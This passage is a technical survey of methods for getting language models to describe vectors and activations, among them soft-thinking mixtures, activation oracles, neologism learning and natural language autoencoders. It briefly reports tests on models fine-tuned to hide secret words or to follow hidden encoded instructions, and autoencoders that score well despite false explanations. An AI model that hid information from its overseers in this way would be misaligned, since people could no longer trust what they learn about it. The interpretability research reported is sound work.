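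Greedy decoding affects how sharply the definitions appear to change with distance and how often two vectors get exactly the same definition. It can't explain why the definitions change, because it is used at every distance.

### Borders without definitions

Whether the changes are really abrupt is easier to decide from a continuous measure of the model's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. They then replaced that vector with points along the straight line between the two recordings and let the remaining layers run. If $A$ and $B$ are the recorded vectors and $F$ is the result after the last layer, they measured

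$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A model that responded evenly would give a straight line.

For prompts with dissimilar endings, such as "the street was very" and "the street was in", the curve was flat at both ends and jumped in between. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. The difference in score between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts "stable regions". They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models and steepened during training.

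In models with random weights, the curve was close to a straight line. These models also apply layer normalisation, so normalisation alone doesn't create the regions and training must play a part. Watkins's hard border between " broccoli" and " transistor" may therefore be more than a side effect of greedy decoding. The evidence is indirect, because Janiak and colleagues changed the activation at the last position after the first layer, whereas Watkins changed the embedding of a word earlier in the prompt. Their experiment also covers only the space between real activations, not vectors a hundred times longer than a token's. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

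Interpolating between the embeddings themselves can give smoother results. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) took points along a straight line from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and asked Llama 3 8B simple questions about them. When they asked whether each point was red, the probability shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model classified every point on the line as a fruit. Apples and bananas are similar, as are "mist" and "dust", so the gradual change is consistent with the stable regions.

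Llama 3 and several other models also gave "green" as the most common colour for points in the middle of the line between "apple" and "banana". Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler possible explanation is that both apples and bananas can be green. Suppose a model gives apples red 60%, green 30% and yellow 5%, and bananas yellow 60%, green 30% and red 5%. If the final scores change linearly along the line, the probabilities at the midpoint are proportional to the geometric means, which are 0.17 for red, 0.30 for green and 0.17 for yellow, so green is the most likely answer even if the model represents no intermediate fruit. Some of the generic definitions halfway between two words in GPT-J could arise in the same way, as weak second choices for both words.

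### Mixtures of token embeddings

Since 2025, researchers have fed models such in-between vectors for a practical purpose. A model that reasons step by step normally picks one token at each step and discards the alternatives. *Soft Thinking* instead feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i e_i .$$

Mixing token embeddings was meant to let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. *Soft Thinking* (2025) warns that models aren't trained on such mixtures, and that long chains of them can become unstable or collapse. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with mixtures, notes that a model can't interpret every point among the token embeddings equally well.

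In GPT-J's geometry, a mixture of tokens lies closer to the centroid than the tokens themselves do. If the tokens' offsets from the centroid have length 1 and are perpendicular, the mixture's distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$, where $p_i$ is the weight of token $i$. This distance is 0.91 for two tokens weighted 90% and 10%, 0.71 for an even mixture of two, and 0.5 for an even mixture of four. The more widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, the closer its next input is to the region where GPT-J gives stock definitions.

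In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, after a mixture with its predictions after each of the two most probable tokens alone. Over nearly a million steps, the prediction after the mixture was usually almost identical to the one after the top token, and often had almost nothing in common with the one after the second. When they set the weights by hand to 60% and 40%, the words likely to follow each token became more prominent in the first two or three layers. After that, the words likely to follow the more heavily weighted token dominated.

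Natural mixtures are a weak test of whether the network favours one ingredient, because most of them are almost entirely one token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that replacing mixtures with their top token left QwQ-32B's internal vectors almost unchanged, with an average cosine of 0.996. It also reports that the mixing weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about what weights of 95.5% and 4.5% would give. Any model should produce similar results from two inputs that similar. The 60–40 mixtures are better evidence that the network favours one ingredient.

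*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) used larger and more varied mixtures and added the control that the other two studies lack. One test combined three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", with half the weight on the first, and asked the model for the colour. A faithful blend would give red 50% of the time, but the prediction was 99.5% red, averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings.

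To find out whether training causes this, Backour mixed two tokens with weights $w$ and $1-w$ and followed the resulting internal vector $h(w)$ through the layers. Its position between the vectors for the two pure tokens is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\,h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2} .$$

If the model preserves the mixture, $\alpha(w)$ equals $w$. The score in the table is 1 in that case and 0 if $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point. Each figure for untrained networks is an average over five networks with the same design and random weights.

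| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The network's design, including its normalisation, distorts mixtures somewhat, and training distorts them much more. The effect grows with model size, as in the study of stable regions. Here this includes Gemma, which was an exception in that study, but the two studies used different generations of Gemma and different measures. After the first layer, the trained Qwen3.5-4B preserved mixtures better than its untrained copies did (0.82 against 0.70), so most of the collapse happens deeper in the network.

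Backour also identified a cause outside the layers. Even if the final scores changed perfectly linearly with $w$, the softmax would turn them into a geometric mixture of the two predictions, and soft thinking feeds that result back in at the next step. With two tokens, no bias towards either, and $u = 2w-1$ measuring the imbalance, each step gives

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right),$$

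where $L$ measures how strongly the two tokens lead to different predictions. Above $L = 2$, small imbalances grow. With $L = 4$, a 55–45 mixture becomes roughly 97–3 after five steps. Below 2, every mixture drifts towards 50–50, so the model can no longer tell 70–30 from 30–70. In trained models, $L$ was mostly above 2. This loop doesn't occur in Watkins's experiments, where the inserted vector stays the same. But greedy decoding has a more extreme version of it, since the program gives full weight to the leading word at every step.

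*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes the benefits of soft inputs for ordinary pretrained models as contested. The useful result for the definition experiments is that trained networks push a blend of two words towards one of them well before they produce any text. So the borders between two words seem partly real. None of these studies used vectors beyond the token zone, so they don't show what happens at a distance of 5 or 500.

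### Controls that would separate the explanations

In Watkins's surveys of random points, angle and norm always change together. To vary the angle alone, an experimenter can fix the norm at $N$ and choose $\varphi$ freely:

$$x = N\,(\cos\varphi\;\hat c + \sin\varphi\;u),$$

with any part of $u$ along the centroid removed first. At $N = 2$, the norm of an ordinary token, an angle of 80 degrees puts the point only 2.4 from the centroid. In the original experiment, it took a distance of about 10 to reach that angle. If the definitions at this point are as varied as they were at 10, the angle matters. If they match those at 2.4, distance does.

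Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes only its norm. The centroid times 6.8 lies at distance 10 from the centroid, where random points gave the most varied definitions. A single prompt at that point would test the two accounts, since a layered ontology would predict a specific theme there and the angle account predicts the centroid's usual stock phrase. The whole embedding of " broccoli" can also be scaled up, which keeps its angle at 30 degrees. GPT-J should continue to describe a vegetable until the norm reaches the low hundreds, and then give its empty-string answer.

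Normalisation also allows an exact test of Drori's account. If an experimenter multiplies both the inserted vector and everything the layers add at that position by 100, the normalised inputs stay the same (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$), so the definition must too. The experimenter can then return the sublayers' outputs to their normal size one at a time. If the definition survives as long as the outputs of a few early attention heads stay enlarged, GPT-J is probably losing something like Drori's mark. If it depends on the early feed-forward networks, GPT-J is losing the processed meaning of the word. A simpler experiment would record the attention from the end of the prompt to the vector's position at each distance, which would show whether that attention collapses between 100 and 250.

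To control for the effect of decoding, an experimenter could sample many definitions for each vector at temperature 1 instead of generating one. Taking 100 samples from each of 20 vectors at each distance would separate the variety among vectors from the variety within a single vector's predictions, which greedy decoding hides. The experimenter could also sample definitions with attention to the vector's position blocked. If vectors at 1,000 and at 0.01 both give the same mixture of definitions as the blocked prompt, no word information is reaching the output at either distance. Comparing the probabilities of the first few tokens would give the same answer with less computation, and no one would have to sort the definitions into categories such as "small round object".

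## Other ways to have a model describe an unfamiliar vector

Nobody trained GPT-J to explain vectors, so Watkins's results depend on what an ordinary definition prompt elicits. Other researchers have trained models to explain vectors or inserted other kinds of vectors, and most of them could check the answers in ways that aren't possible with random vectors.

### Learning from dictionaries

In *Definition Modeling* (2016), Noraset and colleagues introduced the task of defining a word from its embedding. They trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on dictionary definitions, giving it the embedding of each defined word. One change to the network's design lowered its perplexity on definitions by about 10%. Letting it read the word's letters lowered perplexity by about another 5%, but that gain is no evidence about the embedding, because a prefix such as "un-" reveals part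 of the meaning.

Noraset and colleagues wanted definitions to show how much meaning an embedding holds. *Mark my Word* (2019) concludes that a system used for this purpose must not retrain the embedding. *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022) reports that researchers had rarely used comparable embeddings, so nobody could tell whether better definitions came from a better system or better embeddings. Its organisers trained embeddings for several languages and network designs on similar data, and asked participants to define embeddings that their systems had not seen.

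In all this work, a dictionary provides the correct answer. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues came closer to Watkins's problem in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023), where they had a language model describe vectors for which no text existed yet. Their embeddings came from outside the language model, for instance from recommender systems, where a vector can represent a user's tastes. They also had the model describe points between known items, and scored whether the descriptions were consistent with the vectors. In such a space, a point near two films should represent something like both. There is no similar reason to expect a random direction in GPT-J's embedding space to have a particular meaning.

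### Activations inserted into a prompt

A model's activations are the vectors it computes while reading a text, such as the residual stream after some layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) describes a general method for interpreting them. The experimenter runs a source prompt $S$ through a model $M$ and records the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. They then run a target prompt $T$, which might ask what the vector means, through a model $M^*$ and replace the vector at position $i^*$ and layer $l^*$ with the recorded one. Watkins's definition prompt is a target prompt of this kind, but the vector is inserted before the first layer and there is no source prompt.

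*SelfIE* (2024), by Chen, Vondrick and Mao, uses much the same approach to have a model explain its own activations in sentences. Neither method requires training when the model describing the activation is the one that produced it. If a different model describes it, a trained linear map must first translate the vectors.

The inserted vector also needs a suitable length. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 post, took its vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into weighted sums of learned directions called features. The experimenters asked the model "What does X mean?" and replaced the residual stream at X with a feature's direction multiplied by a scale. At scales above the best one, the model began to give generic explanations, much as GPT-J did far out on the ray through a word.

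They looked for a way to choose the scale without knowing the right answer. They tried the cosine between the feature's direction and the residual stream in the 16th layer at the end of the prompt. A low maximum often meant that the model couldn't explain the feature well, but the cosine kept rising even after the explanations had become generic. They also tried the entropy of the answer's first token, which often helped, but random spikes sometimes obscured the pattern. In the end, they judged the explanations by comparing them by eye with texts that activated each feature.

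*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains a small adapter instead of searching for a scale. The adapter transforms the vector before it enters the frozen model at layer 0, and it is trained on features or activations that already have labels. For a space of $d$ dimensions it has $d+1$ parameters, exactly enough for one number that rescales the vector and one vector that shifts it. If that is how the parameters are used, the result has the same form as Watkins's points, $x = c + Ru$, with a learned shift in place of the centroid $c$ and a learned scale in place of the radius $R$. It would be worth checking whether the learned shift ends up near the centroid.

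Watkins's 2024 definition trees show a model's likely answers and their probabilities, rather than only the greedy answer. To build a tree, a program lists the likely next tokens after the prompt, appends each one to a separate copy of the prompt, and repeats the process for each copy. A branch's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probabilities of all branches of the same length add up to 1, so if the program keeps only branches above 1%, the tree has at most 99 at any depth.

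### Training a new word and asking what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made vectors whose meaning they knew. They added one row to the embedding matrix of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that row, so any change in the model's answers had to come from the new vector. The training prompts were questions followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", and the target answers shared a property, such as flattery or brevity. Each new word had 2,100 training examples.

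They then asked the model what the new word meant, although no training example had described it. The model described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such descriptions with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with its description and measures whether the effect is the same.

The table shows how much each wording closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the long descriptions by summarizing the model's answers to twelve questions about the word.

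| Property | Starting word | New word | Long description | Best synonym | Some synonyms given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | 24% | detailed, extensive, lengthy |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% | exact, precise, identical |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% | statement, declaration, text |
| Overuse of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 5% | solitary, lone, isolated |
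| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 33% | unmatched, unrivaled, unique |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 44% | ineffective, unproductive, nonfunctional |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 24% | small, tiny, little |

The long descriptions work nearly as well as the trained words, averaging 83% against 92%. But they don't come only from the model's understanding of the word, because its questionnaire answers show the trained behaviour as well as describing it, and Gemini could summarise that behaviour directly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did so with the word for overusing "like".

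Each new row started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, and many of the synonyms fit that word better than the trained property. "Solitary" and "lone", for example, are synonyms of "single" and have nothing to do with saying "like". For short answers, "accurate" itself was among the synonyms, and asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap without any new word. A fair test would compare the synonyms with those the model gives for the starting word before training.

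A description can pass the plug-in test even if the story around it is invented and no person would have understood it. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, the model described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

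The training also tended to make the new vectors unusually long. To prevent this, Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty of $0.1\max(\lVert e\rVert-1,\,0)$ to the loss for an embedding $e$. In models trained on several wordings, the penalty raised the average effect on the original prompt from 94% to 106%, but it made pairs of new words work less well together.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains an output row for the new token as well as the input row, and uses more varied questions. Both rows start as copies of the rows for "thing", which has less meaning of its own than "accurate" to carry over into later descriptions.

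### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the describing model itself. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that answers questions about activations from the original. The oracle's prompt contains question marks as placeholders, and the experimenter adds an activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$ at each one, after the second layer:

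$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} .$$

This gives every activation the same length as the stream it joins, so no one has to tune a scale.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone it prescribed. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the source text, a task that needs no human labels. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

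Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned (trained further) to hide information. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with the earlier method's 52%. The oracles' training data contained no activations from fine-tuned models. It also contained no differences between two models' activations, but the oracles interpreted these about as well as a method designed for them.

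Oracles usually give an answer even when they are wrong, and the answer doesn't indicate their confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using four oracles and the secret-word task. When the tester could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate directly gave the highest accuracy for every oracle and best separated right answers from wrong ones.

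### Whether the answer comes from the activation

A describing model may answer a question about an activation correctly just by recovering the input text and using its own knowledge, rather than by reading what the original model did with that input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this for Patchscopes and for Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the method that activation oracles build on. The paper defines privileged information as information available only from a model's internals, and not from prompting it.

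Their first experiment used factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. They compared both methods with a model that received the plain text and no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The text alone was enough to answer these questions, so a high score proves little about an activation. The Patchscopes scores are also generous, because the experimenters inserted each activation at every layer in turn and gave credit if any of the outputs contained the correct answer. The scores were unstable too. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran the Llama experiment again in a different order, the average rose from 38% to 49%.

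They then trained a model to turn activations back into the text that produced them. Given the activations for all tokens, it recovered the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. An ordinary model given only this recovered text matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets of questions.

For a stricter test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people and then gave it only a person's name. The describing model had not been trained on the biographies, so it should have needed the activations to answer. LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names' apparent origins, 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and never when they also made up the attributes. The 72% evidently came from guesses based on the names.

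They also trained the describing model on the made-up facts. It then answered about 24% of questions correctly on average when the target model had also learned them, and about 27% when the target had not. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both scores. But a faithful describer should have scored much higher with the target that had learned the facts.

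Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles reached about 14% on open models, compared with about 5% without training. The improvement is small, but it can't come from the input text, which contained only a name, or from facts the oracle had already learned, because it was never trained on the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the target models may not store the facts in an easily readable form. Those models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The secret-word results are stronger evidence because the word appeared nowhere in the text.

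In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) accept that much of what a describer recovers from an activation is the source text. Their system first writes out that text, and a separate frozen model then answers questions from it, so a reader can check the text to see where an answer came from. The method recovered the gist of a text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and its details up to 9.3 points more often. By design, it can't reveal anything the recovered text leaves out.

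### Rebuilding the vector from its description

As Anthropic explains in *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is nothing to compare a description with directly. A check that avoids this is to turn the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The describing copy receives the activation in place of a token's embedding, rescaled to a fixed length. Both learn to reduce the error between the original $h$ and the rebuilt $\hat h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

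$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

An untrained copy wrote nonsense when it received an activation in place of a token embedding. The researchers therefore first trained the copy on text summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which served as example descriptions. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

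The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When this difference was scaled up enough, about half of the completions changed as intended, to "mouse" or "house", though some were clumsy.

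A vector can be reconstructed from a description that is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but used false statements written by Claude as the initial examples. That autoencoder scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 with honest examples, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Even with honest examples, training reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better, with plausible claims making up 64% of those about themes but only 24% of those about details.

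One probable reason is that the false examples still quoted the text's last token correctly. An autoencoder whose initial examples described only that token and what might follow it reached 0.67. A description can therefore score high because of a small part of it, even when the rest is invented.

### Checks that work for random vectors

A random vector has no source text and no dictionary entry, which rules out most of these checks.

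| Method | Vector and where it goes | Describing model trained? | Check | Usable for a random vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition modelling | word embedding, given to a definition network | yes, on dictionaries | dictionary definition | no |
| *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* | activation, at a chosen layer of a prompt | no | facts about the source text | no |
| Self-explanation of features | feature direction, at a placeholder | no | texts that activate the feature | no |
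| Neologism learning | new row in the embedding matrix | only the new row | plug-in evaluation | yes, with a general measure of the output |
| Activation oracles | activation, added after the second layer | yes | secrets and facts that fine-tuning put in | no |
| Natural language autoencoders | activation, in place of a token embedding | yes | reconstruction | hardly, if the definition is short |

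Reconstruction looks promising because it needs no correct answer, but a short definition can't contain enough information to locate a random point. If a description carries $b$ bits, then even the best possible code can explain only about

$$1-2^{-2b/d}$$

of the variance of random directions in $d$ dimensions. Ten tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary carry at most 156 bits, which allows 5% in 4,096 dimensions, and a grammatical definition carries far fewer. Real activations are easier because they are not spread evenly over all directions. Failing to rebuild a random vector would therefore not show that its definition was a bad one.

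Picking the right vector out of a short list takes far less information. Suppose an experimenter has 100 random vectors at the same distance and a definition $D_i$ for each vector $x_i$. For every pair, the experimenter can compute

$$s_{ij} = \log p(D_i \mid x_j) - \log p(D_i \mid \text{no vector}),$$

where "no vector" means the same prompt with attention to the vector's position blocked. A positive score means that the vector makes the definition more likely than the prompt alone does. If definitions depend on their vectors, $D_i$ should score higher with $x_i$ than with most of the other 99. This adapts Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's candidate scoring, and the blocked prompt does the same job as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' comparison with text alone.

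The scoring has to use a different prompt from the one that produced the definitions. Greedy decoding chose each $D_i$ because its words were likely after $x_i$, so the original prompt would automatically favour the right match. Success with a new prompt, such as a story or a question, would be much more convincing, though failure would be harder to interpret because a model can fail to retrieve even facts it has learned when the question changes.

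Experimenters can also adapt plug-in evaluation by putting the vector into ordinary sentences, replacing it with its definition, and comparing the model's next-token predictions in the two cases. As a baseline, they use the definition of another vector from the same distance. They also run the test on real words, for instance replacing " broccoli" with "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk", to find what score to expect from a good definition.

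One can also test a definition by checking how the vector affects the model's output on other text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced intervention scoring, which rates how well one can interpret the effects of changing a feature. If GPT-J defines a vector as a small round seed, the experimenter could add the vector's offset from the centroid to the residual stream while the model processes unrelated text, and see whether words about seeds become more likely. The experimenter would again need to compare the result with the effects of other random offsets of the same length.

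The trained methods, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, would be less useful for studying distance because both rescale the input vector to a standard length.

Neologism learning could supply a non-token vector with a known meaning, which is what these experiments most lack. An experimenter could train a new embedding row in GPT-J on sentences about an invented animal, keep it at an ordinary distance from the centroid, and ask for its definition with Watkins's prompt. If GPT-J described an animal, the experimenter could move the vector outwards or add noise to see when the description failed. If GPT-J described a member of a group even before the vector was altered, the prompt would have failed to reveal a meaning the vector was known to have. The stock definitions of random vectors would then be weaker evidence that those vectors mean nothing to the model.
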